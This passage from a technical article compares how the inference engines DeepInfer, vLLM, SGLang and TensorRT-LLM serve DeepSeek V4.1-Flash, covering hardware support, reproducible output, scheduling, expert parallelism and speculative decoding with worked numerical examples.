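Most of the remaining weights are in MXFP8, which works the same way but with eight bits. NVFP4 is Nvidia's four-bit format, with a separate scale for every 16 weights. Nvidia publishes several DeepSeek models converted to NVFP4, and both vLLM and TensorRT-LLM can load them.

Blackwell GPUs can multiply four-bit numbers directly, but AMD's MI300X and MI325X cannot. vLLM can still run models with four-bit weights on these AMD chips. It stores the weights in four bits to save memory and uses a special kernel to convert them during the multiplication. DeepInfer officially supports no Nvidia GPU older than Blackwell, although testers have run it on the older H20.

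vLLM also saves GPU memory by moving the model's lookup tables, which take 183 GiB, to the server's ordinary memory. With the tables out of the way, four H200s are enough, each holding 81 GiB of weights. On two MI300X GPUs, which have 192 GB each, the weights leave less than nothing for the KV cache: vLLM calculated the available space as minus 13.5 GiB and refused to start. Two MI325X GPUs, with 256 GB each, can run the model.

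The smallest machine in vLLM's recipe is a DGX Station, a workstation with a single GB300 GPU. The model doesn't fit in its 252 GB of GPU memory, so vLLM puts the lookup tables and another 60 GiB of expert weights in CPU memory. The developers measured 90.5 tokens per second for one user and about 420 in total for 16. 雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek's official set-up spreads the experts over 64 to 128 chips for decode alone.

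SGLang's recipe gives settings for the GB300 and AMD's MI355X. Other chips probably work too, since the timings in *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* come from SGLang on GB200 and H200 GPUs. Feature support also varies by chip. SGLang's developers have not yet validated HiCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to ordinary memory, for this model on AMD chips. vLLM rejects adaptive verification, an option that varies how many of the draft model's tokens the main model checks, on AMD chips.

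### Server defaults and structured output

DeepInfer has no API server, while the other three accept requests in OpenAI's API format. If a request for V4.1-Flash contains no reasoning settings, vLLM leaves reasoning on and SGLang turns it off. SGLang converts low, high and max effort into the same numbers as DeepSeek's own API, but vLLM does not. An operator who switches between vLLM and SGLang without setting the effort explicitly may therefore get different answers and bills from the same weights.

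Some features also depend on the software used with the engine, such as Dynamo. According to Nvidia's *Compatibility*, in August 2026 Dynamo could load LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialize a model) only with vLLM. With TensorRT-LLM, it accepted images but not video, and when a user cancelled a request, the engine did not free its resources. These limits may not apply when the engines run without Dynamo.

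Structured output forces an answer into a format that another program can read, usually JSON, which consists of named fields and their values. The user supplies a schema, such as one that requires a field called "age" containing a whole number. At each decode step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The engine tracks the answer's position in the schema, works out which tokens may come next, and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. After the "age" field name and colon, for example, the model can produce a digit but not the word "about". The finished answer always fits the schema, although the age may be wrong.

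All four engines support structured output, which makes a model's answer follow a schema. The SGLang paper by Zheng and colleagues also introduced a shortcut for passages where the schema permits only one continuation, such as a field name. The engine fills in the whole passage at once instead of decoding it token by token. With reasoning models, the schema should apply only to the answer and not to the reasoning before it. Nvidia added support for structured output with reasoning models to TensorRT-LLM in January 2026. TechNode and Global Times list structured output among DeepInfer's features but give no details, so it is unclear which kinds of schema the engine accepts.

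V4.1-Flash writes tool calls in its own markup rather than JSON. vLLM and SGLang each have a parser that turns this markup into a structured reply. If an SGLang operator doesn't turn the parser on, the raw markup appears in the answer. Unlike structured output, a parser doesn't affect what the model writes, so it can't prevent malformed calls.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the engine always takes the token with the highest score, but the same prompt often still gives different answers. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba. It got 80 different answers, and the most frequent one appeared 78 times.

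The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

Suppose a token's score is the sum of 256 and seven ones, which is exactly 263. If one part of the GPU adds the terms from left to right, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 256. If two parts share the work, the first adds 256 and three ones and gets 256 after rounding, the second adds the remaining four ones and gets 4, and the total is 260. Another token with a score of 258 would rank above this one in the first case but below it in the second.

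Real kernels usually add in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller. But an answer involves an enormous number of sums, and two tokens sometimes have almost equal scores, so a small error can still change which token the model picks. One different token can change the rest of the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also change which experts the router picks, which can change the scores far more than the original rounding error did.

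Other users' requests matter because they affect the size of the batch, which determines how a GPU divides its work. A small batch has too few sums to occupy the whole chip, so a kernel may split each sum among several parts of the chip, while in a large batch each part can compute entire sums. Users can't control which batch their prompt ends up in.

A batch-invariant kernel divides every sum the same way and adds the pieces in the same order, regardless of the batch. In the example above, it might always split the sum in two and get 260 instead of 263, so the result is repeatable but no more accurate. The same rule has to apply when several GPUs each compute part of a sum. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes how the engine adds the GPUs' contributions in a fixed order, cuts large inputs into fixed-size chunks, and switches off faster methods that do not guarantee batch invariance.

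Making output repeatable slows an engine down, because it can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 34.35% in SGLang, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original implementation. SGLang's developers achieved this with CUDA graphs, which launch a recorded series of kernels together and made the deterministic mode 2.8 times as fast. An operator would be unlikely to accept a slowdown of a third for an ordinary chatbot, but might for debugging or for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers and small numerical differences can disturb the training.

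Above a temperature of zero, identical scores can still produce different tokens because sampling uses random numbers. If token A has a probability of 60% and token B 40%, a random number of 0.55 selects A and 0.70 selects B. Deterministic sampling generates these numbers from a seed for each request, so they do not depend on the other requests in the batch.

### Reproducible output in the four engines

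DeepInfer has a batch-invariant mode and deterministic sampling, though only on Nvidia's chips. It is the only one of the four engines with a documented way to get reproducible answers from V4.1-Flash.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta. It works on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel chips, and users can combine it with a seed for random sampling. The developers have tested it with DeepSeek's V3, V3.1 and R1, but V4.1-Flash is not on their list. Other models may work too, they add.

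Speculative decoding could be an obstacle. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, the developers' progress tracker, puts it on a wish list with the remark "this might be hard", as it does prefix caching. The list also includes AMD support, which vLLM now has, so its other entries may be out of date too. An operator can switch speculative decoding off, but answers will then be slower.

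SGLang has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. It works with the radix cache and random sampling, so it is useful beyond laboratory tests. However, SGLang rejects this mode for V4.1-Flash. Two of its default kernels for this model work only when there is a single token to process, so the engine switches to different kernels when the batch grows, which may change the results slightly.

V4.1-Flash has another source of variation besides batching. By default on many chips, SGLang runs the model's later layers over only the last 128 tokens of the text it is prefilling. This saves computation, but SGLang's developers note that the results are not numerically equivalent to those of a full prefill. They suggest turning the shortcut off for reinforcement learning if the probabilities must match those computed by the training software. DeepSeek's service also recomputes just 128 tokens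 when part of its cache is missing, so an answer there could in principle depend on whether the cache was still available.

### Ascend support

Of the chips DeepInfer supports, only the Ascend 950 is missing from both vLLM's and SGLang's recipes for V4.1-Flash. For operators in China who cannot buy Nvidia's newest GPUs, support for the Ascend 950 could matter more than the long list of chips the other engines support.

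DeepSeek has published little about how well DeepInfer works on Ascend. The published benchmarks all ran on Nvidia chips, so they give no throughput, response time or cost for the Ascend version. The figure of 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster doesn't show Ascend performance either, because DeepSeek's announcement, as Global Times reports it, does not break the total down by chip type. The engine also lacks both reproducibility features on Ascend, so an operator there cannot repeat an answer exactly to find out whether an odd result comes from the model, the kernels or the batch.

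vLLM and SGLang have a longer public record with Huawei's older chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's engineers and the volunteers behind vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in for these chips, moved quickly to adapt DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, did the same with its own version of vLLM.

As of July 2026, SGLang's *Supported Models* list for Ascend chips covers the A2 and A3 generations. It includes DeepSeek's V4-Pro, V4-Flash and R1, as well as models from the Qwen, GLM, Kimi and Llama families. The DeepSeek entries are converted copies with four- or eight-bit weights rather than DeepSeek's original files, and several come from outside developers. The list has no column for the Ascend 950.

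The development version of the vLLM plug-in supports batch invariance on the Ascend 950, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, but users have to build the plug-in from source with special operators. In version 0.22.1rc, batch invariance worked only on the A2 and A3, and that version's page listed support for the 950 as planned. Anyone who needs reproducible output on an Ascend 950 would currently have to use the development version instead of DeepInfer, and would first have to check whether it can run V4.1-Flash.

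## How do the engines schedule work and divide it across chips?

All four engines prepare the GPU's next batch while the current one is running, and all four can spread a model's experts over many chips. DeepSeek's set-up differs mainly in scale. It decodes on groups of 64 to 128 chips, while vLLM's developers have published results for DeepSeek models with decode groups of eight.

### The gap between decode steps

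The scheduler runs on the server's CPU, its general-purpose processor, and organizes the GPU's work. After each decode step, the CPU reads the new tokens, checks which answers are complete, picks the requests for the next batch, assigns blocks of KV cache and sends the GPU the locations of the data it needs. In a simple engine, the GPU is idle during this work.

Suppose the GPU's work for a step takes 20 milliseconds and the CPU's takes 3. If they run one after the other, the step takes 23 milliseconds. If the CPU does its part while the GPU is computing, the step takes 20 milliseconds and throughput rises by 15%. A 2,000-token answer, at one token per step, then takes 40 seconds instead of 46. With overlap, a step takes only as long as the slower part, so the gain is largest when both parts take equal time, which doubles throughput.

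The gap matters more as GPU code gets faster. 雷峰网 notes that libraries such as DeepGEMM and FlashMLA keep shortening the GPU's part of each step, so the CPU's part takes up a growing share. If better kernels cut the GPU's time from 20 milliseconds to 10, removing the same 3 milliseconds of waiting would raise throughput by 30%.

The CPU can plan the next batch while the GPU is still computing the current one, even though each step needs the token that the previous step produced. Planning requires only the list of requests in the batch and the amount of memory they need. The token can stay in GPU memory, where the next step reads it. The CPU needs the token's value to send it to the user and to detect the end of an answer, but both can happen slightly later. Because of this delay, a request usually goes through one more step after producing its end token, and the engine discards the result.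 For a 500-token answer, that is 0.2% extra work.

### DeepInfer's scheduler step by step

DeepInfer's Zero-Overhead Batch Scheduler works one step ahead of the GPU. With steps of 20 milliseconds, the start of a job looks roughly like this:

| Time | GPU | CPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20 ms | runs step 1 | prepares step 2 |
| 20–40 ms | runs step 2 | processes the results of step 1, prepares step 3 |
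| 40–60 ms | runs step 3 | processes the results of step 2, prepares step 4 |

Most of the difficulty arises because the CPU's information is out of date. 雷峰网 gives the example of a request with 1,000 tokens in its cache. With speculative decoding, the current step may add up to three more, and the CPU has to plan the next step before it knows how many. DeepInfer keeps a count of tokens in flight, which are tokens it has sent to the GPU whose results it has not yet recorded. It adds this count to the known length and reserves cache for 1,003 tokens, plus whatever the next step may add. This may briefly reserve slightly too much, but that does little harm compared with running out of memory in the middle of a step.

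Requests also change position from one batch to the next. Say batch N holds requests A, B and C in positions 0, 1 and 2. B has finished and D has arrived, so batch N+1 holds A, C and D. The CPU sends the GPU a list of each request's position in the previous batch, (0, 2, new), where "new" marks D as having no earlier result. The GPU can then find C's latest tokens at position 2, although C is now at position 1.

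By the time step N+1 begins, the GPU has the count of tokens that step N actually added. If C had 1,000 tokens and gained two, its context is 1,002 tokens long, not 1,003. A small kernel on the GPU corrects the length before attention runs. Otherwise attention would read a cache entry that belongs to a rejected token, and the new tokens would get the wrong position numbers. Making the correction on the GPU avoids the delay of sending the true length to the CPU and waiting for corrected instructions.

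The correction also has to work with CUDA graphs, which have fixed input sizes once recorded. DeepInfer therefore distinguishes the graph's capacity from the number of valid tokens in it.

Finally, the engine has to delay freeing memory, because the GPU may still be running a step that uses a request's cache when the CPU detects that the request is complete. If the engine freed those cache blocks immediately, it could give them to another request and mix two users' data. DeepInfer queues the blocks and frees them during a later step, just before sampling. If the GPU is still copying data, DeepInfer first waits for a signal that the copy is complete. Results can also arrive for a request that the scheduler has suspended to make room. DeepInfer must not apply them as if the request were still running, because the request's token count and cache positions would be wrong when it resumed. At the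 end of the job, a final flush collects the results of the last steps.

The overlap can't keep the GPU fully busy when the CPU takes longer than the GPU. If the CPU took 25 milliseconds in the example, each step would take 25 milliseconds and the GPU would be idle for a fifth of that time. This is most likely when a batch contains many requests, each with its own bookkeeping, but the GPU processes the batch quickly. 雷峰网 therefore calls "zero overhead" more a design goal than a description. The article gives no measured gain for the scheduler alone, so the real benefit may be larger or smaller than 15%.

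### Asynchronous scheduling in the other engines

SGLang's early scheduler ran the CPU and GPU in turn, which left the GPU idle for significant periods, according to tom-jerr's *Evolution of SGLang Scheduler*. In December 2024, version 0.4 replaced it with one that overlaps their work. The CPU code inserts placeholders for tokens the GPU hasn't computed yet, and the GPU later replaces them with the real tokens.

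vLLM added asynchronous scheduling as an experimental option in July 2025 and made it the default in January 2026. In between, vLLM's December 2025 article on large-scale serving put it first in a list of optimizations for DeepSeek's models. The option also exists for Huawei's chips: the vLLM-Ascend guide to V4-Flash switches it on together with expert parallelism.

Nvidia added what it calls an overlap scheduler to TensorRT-LLM in 2025, after the move to PyTorch. The scheduler launches step N+1 before the CPU has checked whether any answer ended in step N. According to Nvidia's documentation, this adds one extra decode step.

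Speculative decoding has been harder to combine with this kind of scheduling because the number of new tokens varies. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* listed the combination as future work for SGLang, which has since added it. DeepInfer's count of tokens in flight and its length correction on the GPU address this problem.

vLLM's code for V4.1-Flash contains a similar solution. Adaptive verification, the option that vLLM rejects on AMD chips, needs kernels that accept sequence lengths on the GPU that differ from those the CPU has recorded. vLLM's recipe, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, reports that the kernels for AMD chips fail this check. They also fail a second one, because their recorded graphs work only if every request in the batch has the same number of new tokens.

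### Why decode uses more chips than prefill

雷峰网 reports that DeepSeek spreads the experts over two to eight chips for prefill and 64 to 128 for decode. The numbers differ because memory limits decode and arithmetic limits prefill.

The model's dimensions, which DeepSeek gives in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, show how much a larger group helps. An expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 by 2,304 numbers, or 35.4 million weights. At 4.25 bits each, they take 18.8 MB. The model has 384 experts in each of 40 layers, and a large decode batch uses practically all of them. A GB200 GPU reads about 8 terabytes per second, which gives these times for reading every expert on a chip once:

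| Chips in the group | Experts per chip in each layer | Expert weights per chip | Time to read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 192 | 144 GB | 18 ms |
| 8 | 48 | 36 GB | 4.5 ms |
| 64 | 6 | 4.5 GB | 0.6 ms |
| 128 | 3 | 2.3 GB | 0.3 ms |

Reading the experts' weights would take at least 18 milliseconds of each decode step with two chips, but very little time with 64. A larger group also processes more tokens each time it reads an expert's weights. If every chip handles 256 requests and each request adds one token per step, the average expert receives 32 tokens per step in a group of eight chips and 256 in a group of 64. Each chip in a larger group also holds fewer weights, which leaves room for more KV cache and so for more requests.

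Prefill gains little from spreading the model across more chips. A batch of 65,536 prompt tokens at 8 billion active parameters per token needs about a quadrillion operations. Two chips that each perform 5 quadrillion operations per second, a generous round figure, take about 105 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes at most 18 milliseconds and can happen during the computation. More chips would finish the batch sooner, but the operator could get the same throughput from several independent pairs, which communicate less.

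Communication is the main drawback of a large group, because tokens move between GPUs in every layer, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out. Suppose the router picks experts evenly and the engine sends one copy of a token to each of the other chips that hold at least one of its six experts. A token then needs about one copy in a group of two chips, four in a group of eight and nearly six in a group of 64. Links within a server are much faster than links between servers, which explains why DeepSeek decodes on supernodes.

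vLLM's February 2026 article on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, written by engineers at Meta and Nvidia, reports measurements that support small prefill groups. Attention throughput began to level off between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens per batch, and the expert layers gained almost nothing beyond 64,000. Two GPUs have room for a batch of that size. Going from four GPUs to two halved the number of communication operations for the experts.

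A small group of GPUs may not have enough memory for the weights. SGLang can keep some of them in CPU memory and copy them to the GPU while it computes an earlier layer, a method vLLM adapted. This works well in prefill because each layer takes long enough to compute that the GPU doesn't have to wait for the next weights. The link between CPU and GPU in a GB200 is also unusually fast, at 900 GB per second for both directions together. For DeepSeek-R1, vLLM moved half of the experts' weight matrices out of GPU memory this way without losing throughput.

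### Group sizes in published deployments

DeepSeek has made its own prefill groups much smaller since early 2025, when it published an overview of the system that served V3 and R1. Other developers have also moved towards small groups for prefill, but they disagree more about decode:

| Engine and date | Model | Chips | Prefill group | Decode group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's engine, early 2025 | V3, R1 | Nvidia H800 | 32 | 144 |
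| SGLang, September 2025 | V3, R1 | GB200 | 2 or 4 | 48 |
| vLLM, February 2026 | V3, R1 | GB200 | 2 | 8 |
| DeepInfer, October 2026 | V4.1-Flash | 8-chip servers and supernodes | 2 to 8 | 64 to 128 |

The H800 has 80 GB of memory and DeepSeek stored R1's weights in eight bits, so the model needed at least nine chips to fit. Newer chips have more memory, and four-bit weights take half the space. SGLang used two GPUs per prefill group with four-bit experts and four GPUs with eight-bit experts.

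vLLM's decode group of eight does not mean that its developers consider eight ideal. The same article lists larger groups among its future work, along with better load balancing. None of these deployments tests several decode sizes on the same model and chips, so it is hard to tell how much DeepSeek gains from going beyond eight or 48. For V4.1-Flash, vLLM's developers checked their GB200 set-up with one instance for prefill and one for decode, as well as with four GPUs in tensor parallelism.

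SGLang used wide expert parallelism before it moved to GB200s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) described a deployment on 96 H100 GPUs. The deployment used data parallelism even for the final stage of the model, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The traditional method divides the vocabulary among the chips, which must then combine their results. TensorRT-LLM added large-scale expert parallelism in mid-2025, also designed for DeepSeek's models and the GB200.

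All of these engines combine expert parallelism with data parallelism for attention. According to vLLM's December 2025 article, tensor parallelism suits attention in V3 and R1 badly because these models compress the keys and values into one shared vector per token, which every chip would need in full. Eight chips would then store the same cache eight times, whereas with data parallelism each chip stores a different cache. This duplication matters less in V4.1-Flash because its cache is so small.

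An engine can also compute while tokens are travelling. vLLM's method, dual-batch overlap, splits a batch in two. While the tokens of one half travel to their experts, the GPU computes the other half, and then the halves swap. Splitting can slow decode, because the GPU may have to read the same weights once for each half. The chips therefore coordinate first to check that the batch is large enough, and operators can set the minimum size. SGLang has a similar method, two-batch overlap. LMSYS found it less suitable for the GB200, whose links are much faster, and overlapped smaller pieces of work there instead. DeepSeek's technical report names a fused kernel for the expert layers, Mega-MoE, which probably overlaps some communication with computation inside a single GPU program.

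### How a group chooses between prefill and decode

The chips in an expert-parallel group must exchange tokens at the same points and in the same order. If one chip starts prefill while the others continue with decode, their exchanges no longer match. Running the two stages on separate groups avoids most of these mismatches, but DeepInfer as released normally runs both on one group.

*DP Attention and TBO for DeepSeek-V4 on MI355X* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how uneven work across GPUs can slow ATOM, an engine for AMD's chips. One of eight GPUs processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens while the other seven decode 16 tokens each. ATOM's communication method requires equal amounts of data from every GPU, so it pads all eight to 1,024. That makes 8,192 slots for 1,136 real tokens, so 86% of the traffic is padding. The seven decoding GPUs also have to wait until the prompt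 has passed through the experts, and they cannot use their recorded CUDA graphs.

In DeepInfer, the chips in a group vote on whether to switch to prefill. In ALL mode, the group switches only when every chip concerned is ready. In ANY mode, it switches if some of the chips have waiting requests. ALL mode wastes less work but could leave a single prompt waiting for a long time, which ANY mode prevents. Each mode has a minimum interval to keep the group from switching back and forth too often.

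After a vote for prefill, each chip tries to schedule its work and the group checks the results, because a chip with a prompt in its queue may have too little cache memory for it or no free slot. Suppose that only chip 3 in a group of eight has a prompt, and that the interval for ANY mode has passed. If chip 3 has room, it runs prefill and the other seven run an empty prefill step, which keeps the communication in order but delays their users' answers. If chip 3 has no room, all eight return to decode. When the asynchronous scheduler is on, part of this coordination takes place between the CPUs, so it disturbs the GPUs less.

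ATOM has a simpler rule, called PrefillDelayer. The first GPU with a prompt waits until all the others are ready, a time limit passes, or too little work is left. SGLang has an option with the same name. In TensorRT-LLM, operators can also hold prompts back for a set number of steps so that the chips begin prefill together.

vLLM's standard scheduler has no separate prefill and decode modes. It can put part of a prompt and the next tokens of running answers into the same batch, so the chips need no vote on which stage to run. A chip without any requests performs a dummy pass to keep the communication going. However, a single long prompt can still delay the whole group, which is one reason vLLM's developers recommend disaggregation for these models. It also lets each group use the better version of DeepSeek's DeepEP library, which has one mode for high throughput and another for low latency.

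The vLLM plug-in for Ascend chips changes the scheduler to balance work between data-parallel groups. According to vLLM's *Balance Schedule Refactor*, the change needs only about five lines of logic. To insert them, the plug-in's developers copied about 615 lines of vLLM's code, part of which later became outdated. They have replaced the smaller copies, but the largest, about 520 lines, will remain until vLLM offers a cleaner way to add such rules. DeepSeek avoids this problem because it can write group rules directly into its own scheduler.

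### Balancing busy experts

Popular experts delay large groups of chips more than small ones, because each chip in a large group holds fewer experts, so a popular one makes up more of its work. Suppose one expert receives three times the average number of tokens and the rest receive about the average. In a group of eight chips, the chip with that expert also holds 47 others in the same layer and has 4% more work than the other chips. In a group of 64 it has 33% more, and in a group of 128 it has 67% more. The delay is smaller in practice, since reading the weights takes the same time however many tokens arrive.

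DeepSeek tries to prevent imbalance between experts during training. For every token, the router gives each expert a score, adds a bias, and picks the six experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the training software raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones, by 0.001 for V4.1-Flash. A small penalty also discourages extreme imbalance within a single text. This evens out the load over the training data, but real traffic may differ, for example when most users ask for help with code.

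Engines therefore correct the remaining imbalance by copying busy experts. For example, if two chips hold two experts each, and the four experts receive 60, 20, 20 and 20 tokens, one chip has to process 80 tokens and the other 40. If each chip has room for a third expert, the engine can put the busiest expert and one other on both chips and split their tokens evenly. Each chip then processes 30 + 10 + 20 = 60 tokens, and the layer takes a quarter less time. The two extra copies use additional memory.

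DeepSeek published EPLB, its algorithm for choosing which experts to copy and where to put the copies, in the same week of February 2025 as DeepEP. vLLM uses EPLB. It counts the tokens each expert receives, adds up the counts over a recent period and across all chips, and calculates a new arrangement at regular intervals. It then moves the expert weights between chips without a restart. Operators have to switch the balancer on, and they choose the period, the interval and the number of extra copies. SGLang also builds on EPLB. TensorRT-LLM can either use a fixed arrangement calculated beforehand from recorded traffic or move experts while the engine is running.

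According to 卜, DeepInfer also balances its experts dynamically. Since vLLM and SGLang took their method from DeepSeek, the balancers probably differ less in principle than in how often they move experts and how much that interrupts the work.

ATOM avoids uneven load by splitting every expert across all eight GPUs with tensor parallelism. A busy expert then adds the same amount of work to each GPU, so the engine doesn't need copies of busy experts or a load balancer. Zhang and colleagues report that this can outperform expert parallelism on AMD's MI355X. But every GPU has to work on every token, so the method suits a single server better than a group of 64 chips.

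## How do the engines cut the computation per token?

DeepInfer, vLLM and SGLang use the same two shortcuts for V4.1-Flash. In decode, speculative decoding lets one step produce several tokens. In prefill, most of the prompt goes through only half of the model's layers. Much of the saving comes from how DeepSeek designed and trained the model, so other engines can get it too once they fully support the model.

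### Speculative decoding

When the batch is small, a decode step leaves arithmetic units idle. Speculative decoding uses them by having the main model process all the draft model's tokens in one step, much as it would a short prompt.

The engine then decides which drafted tokens to keep. According to *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026), the paper on DeepSeek's drafting method, it accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the main model's probability for the token and q(x) is the draft model's. After the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft and takes a replacement token from the main model. If it accepts the whole draft, the main model adds one more token. Either way, each step produces at least one token.

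This rule leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose only tokens A and B are possible. The draft model gives A 80% and B 20%, while the main model gives them 60% and 40%. The engine always accepts a drafted B, but it accepts a drafted A only 75% of the time (0.6/0.8) and otherwise replaces it with B. A then appears in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases and B in the other 40%, which matches the main model's probabilities. In this example, the engine accepts 80% of the drafted tokens.

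If the engine accepts each of k drafted tokens with probability a, independently, the token at position j survives with probability aʲ, because all the tokens before it must survive too. The average number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a).

With a draft of k = 5 tokens and an acceptance rate of a = 0.8, speculative decoding produces an average of about 3.7 tokens per pass of the large model. Doubling the draft to ten tokens raises the average only to 4.6, because the later tokens are rarely accepted.

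With five drafted tokens, the main model processes six tokens per step: the five drafts and the last confirmed token. At an average output of 3.7 tokens per step, an answer takes 73% fewer steps but 63% more arithmetic than without drafting. Speculative decoding therefore helps only while the chip has unused arithmetic capacity.

In a mixture-of-experts model, extra tokens can also increase the amount of weight data read from memory, since each token can need different experts. *AdaSpark* (Liu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured this effect on a machine that served one request at a time. On a small model with 32 experts per layer, a step with eight tokens took 1.64 times as long as a step with two. On a dense model with 2.6 billion parameters, a step with 16 tokens took only 11% longer than a step with two. DeepSeek's large decode groups mostly avoid this slowdown because their batches already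 use nearly every expert.

### How DSpark drafts

A draft model that writes one token at a time needs five passes for five tokens. A model that predicts all five in a single pass is faster, but its choice of each token can't depend on the others. If the answer could begin with "of course" or "no problem", the faster model may propose "of problem".

DSpark combines the two approaches. Three layers compute scores for all five positions at once. A much smaller component, the Markov head, then adjusts the scores one position at a time, based on the token just before each position. After "of", it raises the score of "course" and lowers that of "problem". A full table of such adjustments for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion entries. DSpark approximates it with two narrow matrices with about 51 million entries in total.

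How well this works depends on the text. With seven drafted tokens and the open model Qwen3-4B, Cheng and colleagues measured an average of 5.57 tokens per step in mathematics, 5.12 in code and 3.49 in ordinary chat, including the main model's token.

DSpark also has a confidence head, which estimates how likely the engine is to accept each draft token if it has accepted all the earlier ones. Multiplying the estimates up to and including a given token gives that token's overall chance of acceptance. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the overall chances are 90%, 72%, 50%, 30% and 15%, and the expected yield is 3.6 tokens. Dropping the last two draft tokens reduces the yield to 3.1 but makes the step a third smaller for this request.

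The estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms, because the engine uses them to predict throughput. The raw estimates were too optimistic, with an average error of 3% to 8%. Cheng and colleagues corrected them using separate data, which cut the error to about 1%.

### Why the gain depends on load

The number of drafts worth checking depends on how busy the chips are. As an illustration, suppose a step takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.05 milliseconds for every token in it, and leave out the time for drafting. The engine then produces this many tokens per second in total:

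| Drafts checked per request | 10 requests, a = 0.8 | 10 requests, a = 0.5 | 100 requests, a = 0.8 | 100 requests, a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 952 | 952 | 6,667 | 6,667 |
| 1 | 1,636 | 1,364 | 9,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 2,460 | 1,563 | 9,840 | 6,250 |
| 5 | 2,838 | 1,514 | 9,223 | 4,922 |

Checking all five drafts is close to the best choice with ten requests, even when the engine rejects half of the tokens it reaches. At the same acceptance rate with 100 requests, checking all five is worse than using no drafts.

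At each step, DSpark's scheduler chooses how many drafted tokens to check. When the engine starts, it measures how many steps per second the chips run at each batch size. The scheduler ranks all the drafted tokens in the batch by their chance of being accepted, then picks the number to check that should give the highest throughput, which is the expected tokens per step times the steps per second. It may check all five drafted tokens for a code request and only one for a chat in the same batch.

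Trimming could distort the answers if the decision to check a drafted token depended on which token it was. Suppose both models give A and B 50% each. The engine checks a drafted A because the tokens after it look promising, but it drops a drafted B and lets the main model choose again. The main model then picks A half the time, so A appears 75% of the time instead of 50%. DeepSeek avoids this by setting the number of tokens to check from the confidence estimates of two steps earlier. This also suits the asynchronous scheduler, which needs the size of the next batch before the current step ends.

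Riley reports that trimming in DeepInfer reduces the number of draft tokens checked per step by about 30%, and DeepSeek estimates that this raises throughput by 4% to 7% at its production load. If the baseline is checking all five draft tokens, each request takes 4.5 places in a step instead of six, or 25% fewer. The small gain suggests that adding tokens to a step lengthens it fairly little. If we ignore the correct draft tokens that trimming discards, only about 15% to 26% of the step time would grow with the number of tokens.

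Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains for V4-Flash, V4.1-Flash's predecessor. At equal total throughput, users received tokens 60% to 85% faster than with DeepSeek's previous system. That system drafted only one token per step, so the gain reflects the better draft model and longer drafts as well as the trimming. DeepSeek had drafted only one token because fixed drafts of three or five lowered throughput under heavy load. With DSpark, each request gets roughly four to six places per step when fewer than 200 requests are running, and fewer as the load grows.

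### DSpark in the other engines

vLLM calls the trimming adaptive verification. vLLM (2026) reports that with it, drafts of seven tokens remain useful with up to 256 simultaneous requests. On an August version of V4-Pro, the first drafted token survives more than 70% of the time and the seventh less than 10%. The simple formula fits this well, since 0.7⁷ is 8%.

Adaptive verification is off by default in vLLM, but the commands in vLLM's recipe, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, generally turn it on when an operator with Nvidia GPUs selects speculative decoding. The exceptions are the recipe's large Dynamo deployments on B300 and GB300 GPUs, which check every draft. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations*, a collection of launch commands from hardware benchmarks, has 20 commands for V4.1-Flash. Of the 18 that use vLLM, ten use adaptive verification, six use DSpark without it and two have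 no speculative decoding. Artificial Analysis turned adaptive verification off on one B200 server because it crashes vLLM on B300 and GB300 GPUs at high concurrency, which is when trimming is most useful.

SGLang has supported DSpark with a variable number of checked tokens since July (LMSYS, *DSpark in SGLang*, 2026). According to Liu and colleagues, who read both engines' source code, SGLang trims drafts only if the operator has first run a separate program to profile the checking step. Without the resulting file, it checks every drafted token. Neither of the two SGLang commands that Artificial Analysis features includes that file, so those servers probably check all five drafted tokens.

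Liu and colleagues also object that both engines measure how long checking takes at only one context length or a narrow range of them. vLLM uses 8,192 tokens by default and SGLang stays below about 600, but checking takes longer in longer conversations. This is a weakness for many models, but it probably matters less for V4.1-Flash. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, arithmetic per output token increases by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

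The draft model also needs memory, because it adds about 14 billion parameters by vLLM's count. Artificial Analysis found that on H200 servers the draft model left no room for the KV cache at the default context of a million tokens, so Artificial Analysis limited the context to 262,144 tokens.

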